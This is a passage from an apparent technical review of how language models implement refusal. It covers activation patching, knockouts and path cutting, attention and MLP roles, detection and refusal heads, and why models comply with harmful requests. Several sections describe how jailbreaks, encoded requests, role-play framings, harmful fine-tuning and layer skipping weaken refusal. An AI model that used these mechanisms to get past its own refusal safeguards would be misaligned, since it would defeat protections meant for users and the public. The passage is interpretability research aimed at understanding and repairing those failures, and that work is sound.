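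Failing to restore refusal at one position is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no influence. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) shows that the opposite change can also need more than one position. Replacing the state at only the final prompt position changed the outcome in four or five of seven cases, depending on the layer, while replacing the states across the whole closing stretch of the prompt changed it in all seven.

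### Why a last-layer patch cannot locate a decision

The scores for the next word depend only on the final-layer state at the last position $T$:

$$z = W_U\,\phi(x_L(T))$$

where $\phi$ is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores. If a researcher replaces all of $x_L(T)$ with the state from another run, the scores become that run's scores exactly. This would happen wherever the model had settled the outcome, and even if every layer had contributed equally. A patch at the input to the last layer restores nearly everything for much the same reason, since only one layer's work remains.

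Patching every position can't help locate a decision, whichever layer is patched. If two prompts have the same length and a researcher replaces the states at all positions after layer 5 with those from the other run, layers 6 and above repeat that run exactly. A patch can help locate a decision only if the original prompt can still affect the answer.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) patches the whole state at a single position in different layers to undo an instruction not to use a particular word. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions. In runs where the model had obeyed, the effect then grew to 0.38 at layer 27, the last. Much of that late rise would appear in any model, whatever the mechanism. A rise in the middle layers is more informative, but as *Weight Patching* (2026) points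 out, activation patching finds where information takes effect, not where it originates.

A last-layer patch is still useful as a ceiling for comparison with patches at other layers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) study models that have stopped refusing after further training on harmful examples. They copy states from the original model into the retrained one at each layer, repeating the patch at every generated token. They use the unpatched model as the floor and report the shallowest layer whose patch recovers at least half the last-layer ceiling.

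Two further checks show whether the patch works as intended. Patching a run with its own states should change nothing, and patching in states from an unrelated harmless prompt should leave refusal near the floor. The half-ceiling cut-off is a choice, and in some of the Llama models a different cut-off changed which layer was identified.

### Removing components and cutting paths

In a knockout, the researcher replaces a component's output $u_c$ with an uninformative value $\bar{u}_c$ and measures the loss:

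$$K_c = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with } u_c \rightarrow \bar{u}_c)$$

Setting a component's output to zero is simple, but the component may never produce an output near zero in normal use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, instead replace a neuron's activation with its average on safe queries. They also do this to 300 control neurons and count a candidate neuron only if its effect stands out from the effects of the controls.

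A component may be important even if removing it does little harm, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups restored about 70 per cent of what a removed component had contributed. The effects of knocking out several components also don't simply add up. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disrupting all 144 attention heads harmed performance on a task less than disrupting only the 26 heads in the task's known circuit. Li and colleagues allow for backups by switching off the neurons they have found and leaving them off while they repeat the search, up to three times.

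Path cutting combines a patch with a partial restoration. Weng and colleagues patch the attention updates in a group of early layers, then run the model again with the same patch but with some later MLP updates reset to their original values. If $S_0$ is the refusal evidence in the normal run, $S_P$ the evidence after the patch and $S_{P+D}$ the evidence after the patch and the reset, then

$$\underbrace{S_P - S_0}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{S_P - S_{P+D}}_{\text{blocked by the reset}} + \underbrace{S_{P+D} - S_0}_{\text{remaining}}$$

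Suppose an early patch raises refusal evidence from −4 to 2, and resetting the later MLPs brings it back down to −3. The reset removes five of the six units the patch added, so most of the patch's effect depended on changes in those MLPs.

The equation holds whichever components the researcher resets, so blocking a large share of the effect does not show that the chosen components are special. Weng and colleagues compared their results with those from resetting attention updates in the same layers and from resetting MLPs in randomly chosen later layers. Resetting the random MLPs also blocked part of the effect, though less than resetting the chosen ones.

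Ordinary patching at single sites can't replace this kind of joint test. Changing an early head makes the later head recompute its output, while changing the later head leaves the early one as it was. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that these experiments generally do not show what the later head would contribute if the early one had changed. When they tested this directly on one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, changing the early head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6 per cent of its typical size in the median run. The usual assumption that the later head's effect stays the same therefore held there, but that result doesn't show that it holds in a refusal circuit.

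### States outside the normal range

Any intervention can put the model in a state it would not reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour after an intervention. The intervention can then produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

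*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a single direction can change a model's output even though the model does not use that direction to tell the prompts apart. Suppose the direction combines two parts. One differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The other can affect the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along the combined direction carries the difference from the first part into the second, which changes the output.

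Measuring how unusual the patched state looks does not reliably show whether a patch worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models and checked that these stayed inactive on all the test prompts. In a pronoun task, common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying successful interventions that had used a hidden pathway, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

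Another test restricted later neurons to their normal ranges and checked whether the result survived. It did much better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 per cent in one grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B, but that test searched by optimisation for a direction that worked, with the usual one excluded. Ordinary patches may therefore be fairly safe, but a direction found by optimisation needs more checking.

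In refusal experiments, patching in a state from harmless prompts is a simple control that exposes many false results. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* replaced the state at the start of the response with an average state from harmful prompts, and refusal returned in every case. An average state from harmless prompts had the same effect at every layer tested. The patch had interrupted the jailbreak's continuation, and the model defaulted to refusing whether or not the new state contained a harm signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends patching in unrelated states as a control, along with testing on held-out families of prompts.

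### Metrics based on the first token

Patching studies often measure only the next token, because generating a full answer for every layer and component would be slow. Li and colleagues, for instance, add up the probabilities of the tokens that begin 17 stock refusals:

$$P_{\text{refuse}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{K}} \text{softmax}(z)_t$$

This works only if the first token indicates what follows. "I" can begin "I cannot help" or "I can help".

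Probabilities can also distort the size of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the difference between two tokens' scores. But a patch that damages a complying model in general will lower the score for "Sure", and the change in the difference will look as if refusal has partly returned.

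Suppressing an answer is easier than producing a refusal. Liu, Wang and colleagues took internal states from runs in which Llama-3.1-8B refused and patched them into runs in which it answered. Correct answers disappeared completely, but only 17 per cent of the replies were proper refusals. Counting only correct answers would therefore have overstated how well the patching induced refusal.

### A worked case: the trigger head in Qwen3-8B

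In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank applied several of these methods to Qwen3-8B, and they pointed to different components. The prompts were matched pairs of politically sensitive and ordinary questions. A signal that separates the two kinds forms at layers 15 and 16, and Frank wanted to find the heads that pass it on to the answer.

Direct logit attribution ranked heads close to the output highest, with a head in layer 35 first. Frank then weakened the detection direction in individual heads and measured how far the model moved towards its ordinary answer. Most of the top heads in this second ranking were in layers 22 and 23. Weakening the direction in the top head, in layer 22, closed 8.8 per cent of the gap between sensitive and ordinary prompts. A head in layer 17 came sixth, at 1.8 per cent.

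Frank patched the ten highest-ranked heads from this test in both directions. The outcome measure was how improbable the model found a short continuation that it had written for the ordinary prompt. Let $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(c)$ be that improbability, as a negative log-probability per token, after the sensitive and the ordinary prompt, and let $h \leftarrow c$ mean that head $h$ receives its state from the ordinary run. Then

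$$N_h = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad S_h = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

with Frank averaging the numerators and the denominator over all pairs before dividing. The layer-17 head had the best combination of the two scores, with a necessity of 1.13 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.34 per cent. It ranked only 292nd of the 1,152 heads by direct logit attribution on the same 120 pairs. When Frank removed it, the direct contributions of five of six later heads fell, while that of the sixth rose.

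These results fit the idea that the layer-17 head acts as a trigger and later heads amplify its signal. The head also attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in ordinary ones. Its effect is unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 random sign reassignments produced a combined score as high. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, removing the head weakened the later heads by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for ten random heads at similar depths.

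However, swapping the trigger head's state closes only about 1 per cent of the gap between sensitive and ordinary prompts, so nearly all the difference must involve other components. MLPs account for about 23 per cent of the direct attribution and had larger effects than the trigger head on another internal measure. Frank patched only ten heads, so one of the other 1,142 could be a better trigger.

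Frank found comparable heads in two other models:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Interventions that had internal effects often did not change what the models wrote. Human raters labelled Phi-4-mini's replies to harmful requests without knowing which intervention had produced them. The model refused all 33 requests normally and 32 with its trigger head disabled. It refused 30 with several heads in one layer disabled, a difference that could be due to chance. Only interventions on groups of heads spread over several layers had a large effect, and one reduced refusals to 8. In Gemma, even disabling a broad set of heads only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29.

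Across all the interventions on Phi-4-mini, the change in a projection of the residual stream had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal. Within each type of intervention, the correlation was −0.09, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.22. This change could partly distinguish stronger interventions from weaker ones, but there was no sign that it predicted which requests the model would refuse.

The Qwen results are also limited as evidence about refusal, because Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts. The pairs compare sensitive subjects with ordinary ones, so the circuit may affect how the model handles political topics more than whether it refuses.

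Frank also used the trigger head to study how encoded harmful requests got past Phi-4-mini's refusals. The detection signal fell by 88 per cent, and the requests looked harmless at the trigger's layer. A probe score rose again in later layers, too late for that head to use. When Frank gave the head the state it has on the plain version of the request, an automatic classifier labelled 58 of 120 replies as refusals, up from none. This is better evidence than the knockout that the head matters, though no human checked the labels. The same repair restored no refusals in Qwen, though Qwen had few to restore.

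### An order of work for a harmful-compliance case

Someone who wants to know why a model complied with a harmful request could proceed as follows.

1. **Build matched pairs.** Write a harmless twin of the request and several light rewordings of the harmful version, some that the model refuses and some that it answers. Keep the prompts equal in length so that their token positions line up.

2. **Label the outcomes from complete answers.** Lee and colleagues compared a refusal classifier with a safety classifier on 91,090 replies, and the two disagreed on 9,653. Most of these replies contained no recognised refusal phrase but were rated safe. A human-labelled sample is also worth the effort. Frank's raised the estimated refusal rate in part of the Phi-4-mini data from 58 to 70 per cent.

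3. **Probe the runs that failed.** Include shuffled labels and held-out categories as controls. If good probes find no harm signal in the complying runs, the fault probably lies in recognition, and there may be no lost signal to trace.

4. **Read refusal evidence by layer.** Compare the refused and answered rewordings at every layer. The place where they separate suggests a range of layers for the more expensive tests.

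5. **Patch from refused runs into answered ones.** Start with groups of layers and positions, then narrow the search to single layers and components. Repeat each successful patch with a state from the harmless twin. If that also restores refusal, the patch is probably just disrupting the answer. Then patch in the reverse direction to test necessity.

6. **Cut the path.** Keep the early patch that restored refusal and reset the later components that seem to pass it on. If refusal disappears again, the repair depends on those components.

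7. **Generate full answers under every important intervention.** Include harmless requests, since a patch that makes the model refuse everything has not repaired the fault.

8. **Repeat the interventions with random directions and random layers.** Use many random directions of the same length and an equal number of randomly chosen layers. Weng and colleagues also chose their layers on 50 prompt pairs and tested them on 50 others, which prevents the choice of layers from inflating the result.

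## The components that turn recognition into refusal

Attention brings information about a request to the template tokens at the end of the prompt. To explain why a model complies with a request it recognised as harmful, researchers need to know how that information normally becomes a preference for refusal words.

Two studies from autumn 2026 divide this work among components. Weng and colleagues measured whole attention and MLP blocks. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for individual attention heads and neurons. (The two Wengs are different people.)

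### What each kind of block contributes

Weng and colleagues studied 18 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and the base model behind each. They used 100 matched pairs of prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark.

They measured recognition in two ways. A probe trained on a block's update alone tests whether the update contains information about harm. The second measure tests whether adding the update makes harm easier to read from the residual stream:

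$$\delta = \text{AUC}[\text{stream after the update}] - \text{AUC}[\text{stream before the update}]$$

If an MLP block repeats a harm signal that was already in the residual stream, a probe will find the signal in the block's update, but $\delta$ will be near zero.

Probes could read harm from MLP updates above chance, but adding those updates to the residual stream left harm as easy to read as before, or slightly harder. Probes on attention updates had a higher average AUC than probes on MLP updates in all 36 models, with the largest gap in early layers. Adding attention updates also made harm easier to read, mostly in early layers.

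To measure writing, the researchers used the logit lens and two lists of eight words, with "Sorry" and "cannot" in one and "Sure" and "Here" in the other. A block whose refusal writing $W$ is the same for every prompt isn't responding to harm, so they took the difference between the two kinds of prompt:

$$\Delta W_\ell = \bar{W}_\ell(\text{harmful}) - \bar{W}_\ell(\text{harmless})$$

Each $W$ is the difference between two successive readings of the same stream, so the intermediate readings cancel when all the blocks are added together. With $A$ for attention and $M$ for MLP,

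$$\sum_\ell \Delta W^A_\ell + \sum_\ell \Delta W^M_\ell = \bar{E}_{\text{final}}(\text{harmful}) - \bar{E}_{\text{final}}(\text{harmless})$$

where $E$ is refusal evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP blocks contributed 12.3 to this total and the attention blocks −0.05. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 16.7 and −1.9. MLP blocks contributed more than attention blocks in all 18 chat models, and the last quarter of the layers typically supplied 64 per cent of the positive MLP writing.

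Attention blocks changed the refusal evidence even though their total contribution was near zero. For every unit of evidence they added in some layers, they typically removed 1.2 units in others, compared with 0.32 units for MLP blocks. Some attention blocks may therefore add strong evidence for refusal that others cancel.

The accounting is exact, but it credits the block that makes a signal readable to the final matrix, even if earlier blocks were also needed. If an attention block adds a signal that the final matrix cannot yet translate into refusal words, and a later MLP block converts it, the MLP block gets all the credit. This biases the results towards late layers, which the logit lens decodes best.

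The choice of word lists can also affect the result. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on three models with four pairs of word lists, and MLP blocks contributed more than attention in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Qwen3-8B with a list drawn from its own replies, where attention contributed 7.7 and the MLP blocks 7.2.

The depth at which the writing happens is less certain than the kind of block that does it. In six chat models, the researchers replaced the chat template with a plain-text prompt ending in "Assistant response:" and measured at the colon. The last quarter of the network then accounted for 15 to 79 per cent of the writing. In three models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B, its share was below the 25 per cent expected if writing were spread evenly, and the peak came around 60 per cent of the way through the network. So the late concentration depends partly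 on the chat format.

### Cutting the path

The measurements so far cover each contribution separately, so they don't show whether one leads to the other. To test this, Weng and colleagues first patched one block's update at a time between the two prompts of a matched pair. They did this in 31 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two.

Swapping an attention update changed the final refusal evidence in the expected direction, mostly in middle and later layers, but had little effect on what the MLP block in the same layer wrote. Any effect through MLP blocks must therefore build up over several later layers. Swapping an MLP update changed both the final evidence and what that block wrote, but the second change is almost automatic because the patch replaces the same update that is being measured.

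The path-cutting experiment tests the connection more directly. For each model, the researchers chose one window of layers where attention updates separated the prompts best, and a later window where MLP blocks first wrote refusal evidence consistently. They patched the first window's attention updates from harmful runs into harmless ones and vice versa, with and without resetting the MLP updates in the second window. They made all the changes at the single position before the reply.

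The results below are for models with reasoning off. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused in the original run, after the harmful patch, and after the patch with the MLP reset.

| Model | Patch effect removed by the reset | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% (one direction) | 11 → 24 → 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% and 69% | 11 → 39 → 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% and 87% | 14 → 58 → 16 |
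| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% and 11% | 29 → 29 → 31 |

Both percentages concern refusal evidence, one for each direction of patching. The table omits the reverse direction for Llama because the patch itself had no clear effect there.

The behavioural result is clearest in Gemma. Patching in attention updates from harmful prompts made the model refuse 44 more harmless requests, and resetting the MLP updates in four layers reversed nearly all of that increase. Patching attention updates from harmless prompts into harmful requests raised compliance from 4 to 22 requests in 100, and the reset lowered it to 5. In Qwen3.5-9B, the harmful-prompt patch did not change how many harmless requests the model refused, so the reset had little to reverse.

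When reasoning was on, the patch changed the number of refusals by at most two in 100 in the three models tested. After a model has written its reasoning, its later layers can still attend to that text, so changing one position may have little effect.

Resetting attention updates in the same later layers undid much less of the patch's effect than resetting MLP updates. On 50 new prompt pairs, resetting MLP updates removed 27 per cent of the effect in Llama, 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 83 per cent in Gemma. Resetting attention updates removed 19 per cent in Gemma and increased the effect in the other two models.

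The choice of MLP layers mattered less. Weng and colleagues also reset one randomly chosen set of later MLP blocks per model, equal in number to the selected ones:

| Model | Selected MLP blocks | Random MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% and 69% | 30% and 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% and 87% | 74% and 84% |

The selected blocks did better in every comparison, but only slightly in Gemma. The Llama comparison is hard to interpret because three of its five random layers were among the selected ones. The results support a path from attention through later MLP blocks, but they don't show that a few MLP blocks are the only route.

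The random set in Qwen3-8B happened to be three of its last four layers, close to where refusal writing usually peaks. Resetting them removed less than half as much of the effect as resetting layers around 60 to 66 per cent of depth. One likely reason is that a reset in the middle also changes the input to every later block, which prevents some of the later writing.

In Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma, the attention windows fell between about 35 and 60 per cent of the network's depth, and the MLP windows between about 45 and 75 per cent. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how these middle layers work together, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader description, in which early attention recognises harm and the last MLP blocks write the refusal.

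### Detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads

Chu and colleagues studied six models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and their derivatives. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as a request to make a "bomb" and one to make a "model".

A detection head is an attention head that, at the last token of the prompt, pays more attention to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. With $A_h$ as the attention that head $h$ pays to the word that differs, its score is

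$$D_h = \text{mean}\big[A_h(\text{harmful word}) - A_h(\text{harmless word})\big]$$

The highest-scoring heads lay mostly in early and middle layers.

To find the components that produce a refusal, the researchers let the models answer both prompts. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, which gave a direction $d_\ell$ for every layer. They then scored each component by how far its average output $\bar{o}$ during the refusal pointed along that direction:

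$$c = \langle \bar{o},\, d_\ell \rangle$$

Attention heads with high scores are called refusal heads, and individual MLP units with high scores are called safety neurons. Chu and colleagues propose that detection heads find the harmful word, safety neurons strengthen the resulting signal, and refusal heads in late layers turn it into a reply.

The detection heads respond to more than alarming words. In the three models tested, their signal was roughly three to four times as strong for harmful requests as for harmless ones written to look harmful. Difficult but harmless mathematics questions produced an even weaker signal. When the researchers repeated the method on random samples of the prompt pairs, they found mostly the same refusal heads and safety neurons each time.

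To test the proposed order, the researchers removed detection heads or safety neurons and measured the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction. This contribution fell sharply in both cases, while removing random components had little effect. Since general damage to the model could also explain the drop, they added a patching test, in which they swapped the detection heads' output between the two prompts of a pair and left everything upstream unchanged.

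The figures below give the percentage of the normal difference between harmful and harmless runs that the swap accounted for.

| Model | Harmless output put into a harmful run | Harmful output put into a harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In five of the six models, the swap made the refusal heads follow the detection heads in both directions, so the two groups do not merely respond to a common cause. The result does not show whether the signal passes between them through safety neurons, other MLP units or a more direct route.

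In every model, adding the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it. In patching terms, the detection heads are closer to sufficient than to necessary. This suggests that other components also supply the refusal heads with information about harm, a redundancy like the one Arditi and Obeso found in Llama-2.

The near-zero result for Llama-3 agrees with two other experiments. When Weng and colleagues inserted attention updates from harmless requests into runs on harmful ones in Llama-3.1-8B, a later release, refusal evidence did not clearly change. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly one-sided effect at layer 16 of the same model. In these Llama models, a harmful request seems to leave enough traces elsewhere for the model to refuse even when one source is removed. Chu and colleagues suggest that the path from detection to refusal is more diffuse in Llama-3 or partly bypasses the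 heads they found.

The main weakness of the patching test is that it measures how strongly the refusal heads write along the refusal direction, not whether the model would have refused. The direction also has the same drawback as Xu's measurements, because the researchers calculated it from answers already in progress. A component that only helps continue a phrase such as "I can't provide" would score highly, even if it had no influence on whether the model refuses.

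### Whether attention or MLP blocks do the late writing

The two accounts agree about the first half of the process. Attention brings information about the harmful part of the request to the end of the prompt, and MLP computation then helps turn that information into a refusal. Frank's trigger head in Qwen3-8B also fits this outline.

Weng and colleagues attribute the final writing step to MLP blocks, while Chu and colleagues attribute it to attention heads. But Chu and colleagues could not have found that MLP blocks do this step, because they define refusal heads as attention heads from the start. They also rank heads and neurons separately and never compare their total contributions. Weng and colleagues add up the contributions of all the heads in a block, so opposing heads can cancel out a strong refusal head.

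Nguyen and colleagues found independent evidence of opposing heads. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse in three different ways, and one late attention head worked against refusal each time. A late attention block could therefore contain both heads that promote refusal and heads that suppress refusal, and have almost no net effect.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the MLP account more directly. It measures how much each component contributes to the refusal direction in four models of 2 to 24 billion parameters. Attention blocks accounted for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. MLP contributions were smaller and more evenly spread, and some opposed refusal.

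Differences in depth explain much of this conflict. Siu and colleagues examined only the components before a layer near the middle of each network. Weng and colleagues found most of the writing after the middle, but they also measured words, and the refusal direction can be strong before the final matrix translates it into any refusal word. Attention may therefore write most of the direction in the first half of the network, and MLP blocks may convert it into words in the second half.

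MLP blocks were needed even in the first half. Siu and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components through which removing the refusal direction had nearly its full effect. Across the four models, these sets contained 13 attention blocks and 32 MLP blocks. A block can be in such a set because it passes on or restores a signal, even if it adds little that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests.

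Experiments on weights suggest that MLP blocks contribute more to refusal than attention does. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied parts of a safety-trained reasoning model, RealSafe-R1-7B, into its base model. Copying the MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying the attention weights, and the strongest group of MLP layers was in the middle of the network. Copying selected groups could also work better than copying all the MLP weights, so their effects do not simply add up. The tests used only prompts on which the two original models disagreed. MLP blocks also hold most of the weights in such a model, so copying them transfers more of what training changed.

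Which components turn recognition into refusal may also depend on how the model learned to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attention head had the largest effect after training on example replies, and the last MLP block had the largest effect after training on replies with written reasoning. After training on preferences between replies, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. However, they examined individual components only in the five layers with the largest patching effects. Those layers tend to be late ones whatever the mechanism, so the search could easily have missed important components in the middle layers.

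Late layers may determine the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified 50 MLP neurons in the last fifth of Qwen3-4B that strongly favoured refusal words over compliance words. Disabling them changed the form of the reply to 80 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, but the model hardly ever complied, so the neurons mainly affected which refusal template it used.

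Khindkar and Povarova saw a similar change in Gemma-2-9B. Disabling its harmful-content features affected refusals most selectively about halfway through the network. Disabling them about three quarters of the way through also changed the form of the refusals, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". This change would greatly lower a score based on refusal words, even when the model still withheld the harmful help.

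MLP blocks probably contribute most to making refusal readable as words, but the largest late contributions are a poor guide to where the model decides to refuse. The path-cutting results are better evidence that MLP blocks affect the decision, because resetting these blocks, mostly in the middle layers, changed whether models refused.

### Whether refusal has a single location

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal depends on a compact part of the model. They began with weights that an earlier method had linked to refusal, which were spread over all the layers. Disabling all these weights stopped most refusals. They then searched for the smallest continuous range of layers in which disabling the weights had nearly the same effect. They decided in advance to count a range as localised only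 if it covered at most a quarter of the layers.

In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, five to seven consecutive layers, or 11 to 16 per cent of the network, were enough. Orgad and colleagues compare refusal to a gate that the computation has to pass through.

They ran the same search on the weights that the models need to write harmful answers, and found no compact range. In Llama, the smallest successful range covered half the layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. This helps explain why a local failure of refusal can have such serious results, since the ability to write the harmful answer is spread through the model and remains available.

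A replication of Arditi and colleagues' work, run on Llama-3.1-8B, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The author first identified the middle layer whose refusal direction had the strongest effect when used alone, then removed each layer's own direction from the residual stream, once at all 32 layers and once at every layer except that one. The model almost completely stopped refusing both times. The author concluded that refusal is spread redundantly over the layers and that no single layer is necessary.

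The second experiment does not quite test that claim. The researcher left out one layer only by not intervening there. The layer still wrote to the residual stream, and the intervention at the next layer could remove most of whatever it wrote along the refusal direction. So the result shows that intervening at the middle layer was unnecessary, but the layer's own computation may still matter. Testing that would require disabling the layer and leaving the others alone, which is closer to what Orgad and colleagues did.

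Their search finds a narrow range whose loss is enough to disrupt refusal, but it doesn't rule out other ranges with the same effect. If refusal requires several steps in sequence, breaking any one of them could stop it. The gate is also not clearly separate from recognition. After the researchers disabled the full set of refusal weights, Qwen2.5-14B identified only 18 per cent of harmful requests as harmful when asked, compared with 99 per cent before. Llama still identified 99 per cent of harmful requests, but it now also called 63 per cent of harmless requests harmful.

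Recognition itself may be harder to locate. Orgad and colleagues found a set of weights in Qwen2.5-14B that they could disable to remove its ability to identify harmful requests, leaving most of its other abilities intact. They found no such set in Llama, where harm detection, trivia performance and the coherence of the model's writing declined together.

Siu and colleagues also tested how concentrated refusal is. Removing the refusal direction from 28 to 48 per cent of the components before the middle layer had 88 to 101 per cent of the effect of removing it from the whole stream. They call these sets of components sparse, although the largest contains nearly half of the components. Removing the direction only from the components outside the chosen set had almost no effect in two models, but it worked on 18 per cent of harmful prompts in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 35 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Mistral-Small-3.2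 and Qwen3-4B therefore seem to have more redundant routes to refusal.

Redundancy also varies with training. In Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen and colleagues found similar effects across all the components they tested after two of their three training methods, but uneven effects after training with written reasoning. Model size may also matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored weights by their contribution to refusal. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring weights were spread over most of the layers, with slightly fewer in the early ones, while in an 8-billion-parameter model they were concentrated in the second quarter of the layers.

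Different kinds of requests may use different components. Khindkar and Povarova found that refusals of harmful content and refusals to discuss hidden instructions stayed partly separate into late layers. They take this as evidence for two refusal circuits rather than two detectors that feed a single shared circuit.

The best layer for restoring refusal also changes with the prompt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how a role-play framing alters a model's internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and added back the part the framing had removed. The most effective layer differed between models and between framings. At its best, the repair raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points for one framing but by only 0.2 for another. This variation suggests that jailbreaks do not all disrupt the same gate in the same way.

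Some of the disagreement comes from researchers removing components in different ways. Setting a component's output to zero can change it by a different amount than setting it to an average value, and the amounts vary between prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats each removal as a dose, measured against how much the component's output normally differs between two contrasting runs. A large dose could make an unimportant component look essential, and a small dose could make an important one look redundant.

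The evidence fits a process that narrows in the middle better than it fits either extreme. Several attention heads can supply information about harm, a fairly short run of middle layers strongly influences whether that information leads to refusal, and many later components can express the result. However, direct tests of the narrow part cover only three models, and none followed individual requests that the model had recognised as harmful but answered anyway.

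### Reported locations

In the table, depth is the share of the way from the first layer to the last.

| Model | Depth | What the study located | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45–58% | MLP blocks whose reset undid an attention patch | Weng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 60–66% | The same | Weng and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68–74% | The same | Weng and colleagues |
| 18 chat models | Last quarter | Most of the positive refusal writing by MLP blocks | Weng and colleagues |
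| Six models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | Early to middle | Heads that attend to the harmful word | Chu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middle third | Narrow range of weights on which refusal depends | Orgad and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | Between half and three quarters | The same | Orgad and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B | About half | Features with the most selective effect on refusal | Khindkar and Povarova |
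| Qwen3-4B | Last fifth | Neurons that affect the wording of a refusal | *Perturbation Probing* |

These rows locate different things: information about harm, influence over the decision, or the production of refusal words. A single model could have all three at different depths. The term "refusal head" also varies in meaning. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) uses it for heads that attend to an empty reasoning section in the prompt, and finds the most influential ones in lower layers, whereas Chu and colleagues' refusal heads are in late layers.

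The selection rules also differ. Weng and colleagues chose the earliest sustained MLP writing after the attention window for their path-cutting test, so the layers in their first three rows would probably be later if they had chosen the strongest writing. Orgad and colleagues looked for the shortest range that passed a threshold, and a stricter threshold could have widened it. They also disabled weights, which affects every token, whereas the path-cutting test changed one position. Despite these differences, the two rows for Llama-3.1-8B overlap slightly, which is modest evidence that its middle layers matter. The same percentage in two different models is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because models with different architectures and training need not perform the same step at the same relative depth.

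## Three cases where harm is recognised and refusal still fails

Models comply with undisguised harmful requests in three settings: when they skip some of their layers, when they run their layers fewer times than usual, and when the request is in a language with little training data. In each setting, researchers can still decode harm from the model's internal state, so compliance more likely results from a fault in later computation than from a failure to recognise harm. Disguised requests are less useful for finding where the harm signal is lost, because a disguise can weaken both recognition and refusal.

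### Models that skip layers

Some models save computation by skipping layers. A router, a small trained network, decides which layers to run for each token. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris tested how this affects refusal in FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that always runs layers 1 to 16 but can skip any of layers 17 to 32.

FlexiDepth kept 93 per cent of the original model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, but it gave harmful answers much more often. To find out when skipping layers mattered, the researchers made the model run all its layers while processing the prompt, while generating the answer, or throughout.

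| | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 8.33% | 3.77% | 4.4% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| All layers run for the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| All layers run for the answer | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| All layers run throughout | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

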